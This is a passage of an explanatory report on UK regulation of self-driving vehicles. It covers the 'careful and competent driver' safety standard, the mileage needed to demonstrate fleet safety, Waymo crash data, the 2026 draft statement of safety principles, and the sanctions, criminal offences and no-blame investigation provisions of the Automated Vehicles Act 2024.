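Several respondents wanted the government to aim for no deaths or serious injuries. In its reply to the consultation, the government argued that a higher standard could stifle the technology and lose the safety improvements it would bring. That argument holds only if a stricter rule would exclude vehicles that are already safer than the drivers they replace, and in 2022 there was little evidence on whether it would. In 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee called the government's safety ambition "too weak and too vague" and recommended a clearer threshold. The government rejected the recommendation,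 pointing to the statement of safety principles it intended to publish.

#### Consumer law

One respondent argued that "careful and competent" is a criminal law standard and "materially lower" than the civil standard for consumer products. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and people may expect more of a machine than of a driver. The Department for Transport replied that the safety ambition sets only a minimum for driving performance and that vehicles must also satisfy product safety law. The department thereby accepted that the two standards can differ, so a company could satisfy the regulator and still lose a product liability claim brought by an insurer.

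### Why the standard has no number

In a report published alongside CAM 2025, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, warned against setting a percentage target for safety, although one would remove much of the vagueness. According to the UK government's summary of the advice, nobody could know whether a target set in advance would show that self-driving vehicles were safe, because the vehicles were not yet widespread, would differ from each other and would operate in different places. The centre preferred a system of standards, certification and inspection that would improve safety over time.

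Deaths best illustrate how hard it is to show that self-driving vehicles are as safe as human drivers. In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads. Official estimates put traffic that year at roughly 325 billion vehicle miles, or one death for every 190 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*n*/190 million). That chance drops to 5% at about 570 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take more than 11 years. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 900 million miles.

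Proving that a fleet is better takes much longer. A fleet that killed 20% fewer people per mile would need to drive about 13 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference at the same level of confidence. If careful drivers had a tenth of the average death rate, showing that a fleet matched them would take 5.7 billion miles without a death. The Law Commissions cited calculations by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, that also put the distance needed in the billions of miles.

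Injuries are much more common than deaths. PACTS put the British rate at 425 reported casualties per billion vehicle miles in 2021, so a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about seven million miles without a casualty. The case against a numerical target is therefore strong before a vehicle is authorised, when it has driven little in Britain, and weaker once thousands are in use. The Law Commissions also expected the standard to be used mainly after deployment.

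PACTS suggested a ceiling of 43 casualties per billion miles "as a point for debate", based on the assumption that careful and competent drivers were responsible for at most 10% of casualties. The calculation is flawed because it divides those drivers' casualties by everyone's miles. If careful drivers covered 80% of the distance, their own rate would be about 53.

#### Evidence from Waymo

The best crash data come from Waymo, an American company that runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat. In its 2026 consultation on the safety principles, the Department for Transport cited peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The research found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims,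 using Waymo's data over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

These results weaken the argument that a standard above the average driver would keep useful vehicles off the road. At least in the places where Waymo operates, they also weaken Cycling UK's prediction that protecting people in cars would put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. But they come from one company on American roads, which are more dangerous than British ones, and 56.7 million miles is far too few to establish the effect on deaths.

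The comparison is also with human drivers in general, rather than competent and careful ones. A fleet with 85% fewer crashes than average would be safer than the careful driver in the invented example above, who has 60% fewer, but it would exceed PACTS's ceiling, which is 90% below the average. Whether Waymo's cars drive as safely as a competent and careful human depends on how that standard is defined, and nobody has yet agreed on a definition.

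### From the ambition to the statement of safety principles

Section 2 of the 2024 Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which CAM 2025 had called the National Safety Principles. The minister must write it with two aims in mind. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver (the Act's wording is "equivalent to, or higher than"), and Britain's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The words "or higher" let ministers raise the standard without a new Act. The second aim also covers the case in which self-driving cars replace mostly careful drivers and make the roads less safe.

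Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. They must also report every year on how the whole self-driving fleet performs against it.

#### The 2025 call for evidence

The government asked for evidence on the principles between 10 June and 1 September 2025. The Department for Transport received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, but none from a disability group or an academic body. Respondents repeated many of the arguments made in 2022. Some thought a careful driver was too low a standard for a machine that never gets distracted, while others thought it was realistic. A few pointed out that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving do not set an absolute standard either.

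When asked what careful and competent driving looks like, most people described behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle smoothly, anticipating hazards, obeying the rules and looking out for others. Of the 59 who answered a question about fairness, 85% wanted a principle on fairness.

#### The public workshops

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that the share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

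The organisers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average driver, and support grew once people understood the phrase that way. Without that explanation, they disagreed widely about its meaning. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the term should mean the top 5%. The researchers recommended defining it as the standard of only "the very best drivers".

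That reading is stricter than the criminal law suggests, since every motorist who falls below the careful and competent standard commits an offence. The workshops show that people will support the benchmark if it means excellent driving, but they are weak evidence of support for the legal minimum.

Participants also distrusted manufacturers' safety claims. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety results.

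#### The 2026 draft

The Department for Transport published a draft statement on 17 June 2026. It set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although it could have gone higher. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard. It also argued that a stricter British rule might delay authorisations by going beyond a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which contains the same benchmark.

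The draft contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
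10. suit the territory in which they operate.

The department again rejected a numerical target because early fleets would be too small to produce significant results, casualty figures would arrive too late to inform authorisation, and problems with some police forces' records made local comparisons unreliable. It assumed that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. The annual reports will have to show whether this is true, because the draft sets no crash rate at which a fleet would fail.

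The tenth principle partly defines the human benchmark. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. This excludes much of the bad driving that lowers the average, and is close to the interpretation Cycling UK wanted.

The draft gives individual groups of road users less protection than the Law Commissions had proposed. The Commissions had written that no group should face greater risks than it does now. Under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which appears to allow a smaller one.

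The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework to check whether self-driving vehicles drive carefully. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to help with authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

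The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK supported the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The safety debate has also moved beyond driving behaviour. Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported in late November that the Institute of the Motor Industry wanted compulsory standards of competence for technicians who work on driverless vehicles.

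The government had not published a final statement of safety principles by early December 2026. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would present one for approval in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. Both Houses must vote for the statement before it takes effect, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

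## How companies would be penalised when vehicles break the rules

The Law Commissions and the government agreed that a regulator should hold the ASDE responsible when a self-driving vehicle breaks traffic rules. They also agreed on most of the regulator's powers, but not on what it should have to prove before using them.

### Learning from mistakes or punishing them

The Law Commissions wanted the industry to move towards a "no-blame culture", which the Department for Transport compared to aviation's approach to safety. Air accident investigators try to find out what caused an accident rather than who to blame, so pilots and airlines have less reason to hide errors.

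This approach suits software because cars of the same model usually run the same program, so thousands of them can repeat one car's mistake until the company corrects it. The company also holds most of the evidence, and will probably share it more freely if an honest report does not lead to a fine. Many mistakes may involve little carelessness. The Law Commissions suspected that most would happen because a car missed a sign or its maps did not show a new speed limit. A company could not report a breach of a new limit until it learned that the limit had changed.

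The case for penalties is that the user-in-charge has immunity, so nobody answers for the driving unless the company does. A company could otherwise save money by testing less or updating its maps rarely, while other road users bore the risk. The Department for Transport accepted the no-blame principle but wanted to penalise an ASDE if its lack of due diligence, or reasonable care, led to an incident. The Law Commissions did not oppose penalties. They cited a 2006 review by Richard Macrory, which argued that regulators should usually begin with advice but need effective sanctions to back it up.

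A regulator can pursue both aims if it can tell carelessness from bad luck. The UK government thought this would depend on whether a vehicle's actions could be "explained" after an incident. It described explaining them as a new area of research, so in the early years the regulator would often have to act without knowing the cause.

### Seven sanctions

CAM 2025 proposed sanctions ranging from an informal warning, through a compliance order and a civil penalty, to suspension of authorisation. The regulator would choose between them according to the severity of the breach. The Law Commissions had recommended seven sanctions for no-user-in-charge operators (recommendation 56) and a nearly identical set for ASDEs (recommendation 24). Of the 68 respondents to the proposed list, 58 supported every item.

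| Sanction for operators | Purpose | Power in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Informal and formal warnings | Correct a problem without a penalty | No specific power |
| Civil penalty | Fine the company without going to court | Section 36 |
| Redress order | Make up for harm or inconvenience to road users | Section 35 |
| Compliance order | Make the company put a problem right | Section 34 |
| Suspension of licence | Stop the operator temporarily | Section 13, through regulations |
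| Withdrawal of licence | Stop the operator permanently | Section 13, through regulations |
| Recommendation to attend a restorative conference | Bring managers together with the people harmed | None |

Several companies worried that compliance orders would let the regulator dictate technical repairs. Five AI, a developer of driving software, warned that a change ordered by the regulator might cause a fault elsewhere. It added that a company might prefer to fit a better sensor instead of rewriting the software. The Law Commissions agreed that for technical problems the regulator should specify only the result. Section 34 of the Act allows ministers to specify only the result but does not require it, so they could still dictate the repair.

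Insurers already compensate crash victims, so redress orders are for people whom insurance does not help, such as bus passengers delayed because self-driving cars keep using the bus lane. The Law Commissions pointed to the energy industry, where three firms agreed to pay £10.5 million into a redress fund after a power cut in August 2019. Section 35 covers "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as loss and damage.

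In the Law Commissions' example of a restorative conference, senior managers of an insurance company in Australia visited remote Aboriginal communities where it had mis-sold policies. The company then agreed to compensate the policyholders, set up an education fund and hold an internal inquiry. The UK Parliament left such conferences out of the Act's civil sanctions, although a company could still attend one voluntarily.

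The Law Commissions saw suspending or withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation as last resorts. They wanted the in-use regulator to be able to suspend an authorisation but only recommend its withdrawal, with the body that had granted it making the decision. Section 8 of the Act gives the Secretary of State both powers. Suspension hurts owners, who lose a feature they have paid for. The Law Commissions thought compensating them would distract a safety regulator, and left the matter to existing consumer law.

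### A car in a bus lane

CAM 2025 used the example of a self-driving car that enters a bus lane. If a council camera records the car there, the council sends a penalty notice to the registered keeper, who replies with data showing that the car was driving itself. The council then refers the case to the regulator, which may sanction the ASDE rather than the people in the car.

Under recommendation 21, the regulator could apply a sanction only "if the infraction has been caused by the ADS [automated driving system] feature/s". In a bus lane case, for example, it would have to show that the car was in the lane, that the system was driving and that the system caused the breach. The Department for Transport objected that it would not always be possible to determine the cause, "certainly in the early days". It proposed that evidence that the car was driving itself should be enough, since insurers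 would need to establish that anyway.

The difference would matter if, for example, roadworks had partly hidden a sign and the car's records did not show why it changed lanes. If the company blamed the roadworks, the regulator would probably have to drop the case under recommendation 21, but could still act under the government's version.

The government's version is fairer when the cause is unclear. The company designed the system and knows most about how it works, so it can explain what happened better than the regulator can. Requiring the regulator to prove causation would favour companies whose systems are hardest to explain. Councils don't have to prove why a human driver strayed into a bus lane. The regulator could fine a careful company for someone else's mistake, but it can avoid this by ordering the company to fix the problem and saving fines for cases with evidence of carelessness.

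The Law Commissions described a similar process in the text of their report. Once the regulator established that a breach occurred while the system was driving, it would ask the company how and why it happened, and then choose a sanction. Penalties would not be automatic, and the company would not simply receive a £130 fine as a human driver would. The disagreement was therefore mainly about the wording of the recommendation, but a company could have relied on that wording in an appeal.

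The UK Parliament adopted the government's version. Under section 44, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something while driving itself that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Ministers do not have to prove why it happened. They must also assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical driver's state of mind, so an offence that depends on proof of intention would not count.

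The one exception based on cause is that ministers cannot penalise the ASDE for an infraction that appears to have been "wholly caused" by a licensed operator breaking the rules that apply to operators. If the ASDE was partly at fault, it remains liable.

Parliament also went further than the government's 2022 argument about due diligence. A company cannot avoid a fine under section 36 by showing that it took reasonable care, and section 8 allows ministers to withdraw an authorisation after a single infraction. Even a careful company therefore depends on ministers using these powers with restraint. In 2022 the Department for Transport promised that enforcement would follow the Regulators' Code, which expects regulators to publish how they respond to breaches.

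#### Fines and appeals

Before issuing a compliance, redress or penalty notice, ministers must tell the company what they intend to do and why, and consider its reply. They can also charge the company for the reasonable costs of the investigation, including expert advice, if they warned it that they might. The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent court-like body, on grounds set by the UK Parliament. It can argue, for example, that the infraction did not happen, that the operator wholly caused it, or that the fine is unreasonable, which is a careful company's best chance of reducing the fine.

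Section 36 also allows fines for ignoring notices or breaking the conditions of authorisation, with an extra sum for each day a breach continues. The Law Commissions had expected the most serious penalties to go to companies that failed to respond properly to a compliance order.

### Withholding or falsifying safety information

Enforcement depends heavily on information from the companies, so the Department for Transport supported new criminal offences. It described them as a "final resort" and predicted that prosecutions would be very rare. Recommendation 65 set out six offences, which the Act largely follows.

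| Offence in recommendation 65 | Who commits it | Section of the Act | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An ASDE that withholds or falsifies safety information when seeking authorisation | 24 | 5 years |
| B | An operator that does the same when applying for a licence | 24 | 5 years |
| C | Either company, when answering a regulator's request | 20 and 24 | 2 or 5 years |
| D | A senior manager who consents to or connives in offence A, B or C | 27 | Same as the company's offence |
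| E | The person who signed the safety case or the reply to the regulator | 26 | Same as the company's offence |
| F | Anyone guilty of offences A to E, if a related incident kills or seriously injures someone | 25 | 14 years |

Courts can also impose fines. A company cannot be imprisoned, so the prison terms matter mainly to individuals. To convict a senior manager, prosecutors must prove that the manager agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. But the person a company nominates to take responsibility for its information is guilty of the company's offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. They could be convicted even if the company has a due diligence defence.

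The aggravated offence applies only when the crash involves the risk that the company hid. Suppose a company conceals tests showing that its car often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. If the car then seriously injures a cyclist at dusk, the company may have committed the aggravated offence. If the car instead hits a lorry at noon for an unrelated reason, only the basic offence applies. Prosecutors do not have to prove that disclosure would have prevented the crash, but the company has a defence if it proves that its earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

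The regulator also needed its own search powers. Police can normally get a warrant to search for evidence of an offence, but the Law Commissions pointed out that once it is clear a car was driving itself, there is no driving offence to investigate. Section 28 of the Act therefore lets ministers apply for warrants to search premises that an ASDE or operator uses. Ministers can also demand documents and interviews with staff.

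The UK Parliament gave people who answer these demands some protection. Prosecutors generally cannot use someone's statement against them in a criminal trial, except for offences such as giving false information. Ministers can still use the information when deciding on civil sanctions, so an honest answer may lead to a fine for the company. Companies therefore still have some reason to fear punishment, which limits how far the scheme can encourage openness.

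### Misleading marketing

Recommendations 34 to 38 dealt with companies that advertise driver assistance as self-driving. The Law Commissions proposed making it an offence to use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to promote unauthorised technology. A second offence would cover any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether they need to watch the road. Companies outside Great Britain would have a defence if they had taken proper care not to mislead British drivers. The Department for Transport supported the offences because a disreputable developer might otherwise avoid authorisation and let customers think its car could drive itself.

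The department wanted to exempt dealings between businesses. A software developer could then tell a carmaker that its system was self-driving before anyone had authorised a vehicle containing it. The department reasoned that the carmaker would not be at risk of using the vehicle unsafely.

The UK Parliament limited the offences in sections 78 and 79 to marketing aimed at "end-users". The definition excludes people who use a vehicle commercially to develop, make or supply it. A taxi company that buys cars for its fleet appears to count as an end-user, so the exclusion does not cover every sale between businesses.

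Both marketing offences carry up to two years in prison and can be committed anywhere in the world. Under section 79, courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally, so a company cannot defend confusing marketing by proving that its car can. Under section 80, directors can be guilty through neglect, which is easier to prove than the consent or connivance required for the safety information offences.

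### Investigating collisions without blame

Recommendation 32 called for an independent unit to investigate serious, complex and high-profile collisions involving self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport planned to give this work to the proposed Road Safety Investigation Branch, which would also cover other vehicles and would not be fully operational until 2025/26. The branch would look for ways to prevent collisions without assigning blame. The in-use regulator would handle sanctions.

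The branch depended on the Transport Bill, which was abandoned. For self-driving vehicles, Parliament instead provided for specialist inspectors in sections 60 to 77 of the 2024 Act. Their job is to find the causes of incidents and reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require the police to let them interview a witness first, even if the witness is a suspect.

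The inspectors are less independent than the Law Commissions' wording suggests. They must be civil servants, they serve on terms set by the Secretary of State, and they report to the same minister who authorises vehicles and fines companies. But Britain's air accident investigators also work within the Department for Transport, so this arrangement does not rule out impartial investigations.

An inspector's report cannot express an opinion on blame, but it can include findings from which readers could infer blame. Ministers may make regulations on whether courts can use the reports and when inspectors can share evidence. If the regulator could use that evidence to fine companies, their engineers would have good reason to be guarded with inspectors. The no-blame approach therefore depends partly on rules that ministers have not yet written.

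### Rules still to be written

Ministers cannot yet use the Act's sanctions against an ASDE, because under section 2 they cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. The permit scheme for passenger services has separate civil sanctions under section 84, which are already in force.

The government sought views on the remaining rules in the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). This call for evidence ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2026, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*). Its second chapter covered in-use regulation, incident investigation and cyber security (Highways News, *DfT issues call for evidence*). In June 2026, a notice first published by the Welsh Government (2025) still listed the responses as under review. PACTS expects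 a further consultation on the main regulations, followed by separate regulations on monetary penalties.

The main points still to settle are:

- the maximum fine and the maximum extra sum for each day of a continuing breach
- whether traffic commissioners, who regulate lorry and bus operators, will issue or review penalties
- which incidents police and councils must report to the regulator
- when the regulator can suspend or withdraw an operator's licence
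- how inspectors will publish their reports and share evidence.

The Law Commissions deliberately left the size of fines to the government, but cited data protection law as one model, which allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a carmaker with a turnover of £50 billion, 4% would be £2 billion, while a fixed limit of £17.5 million would be 0.035% of turnover. Section 36 allows ministers to base the limit on turnover but does not require them to.
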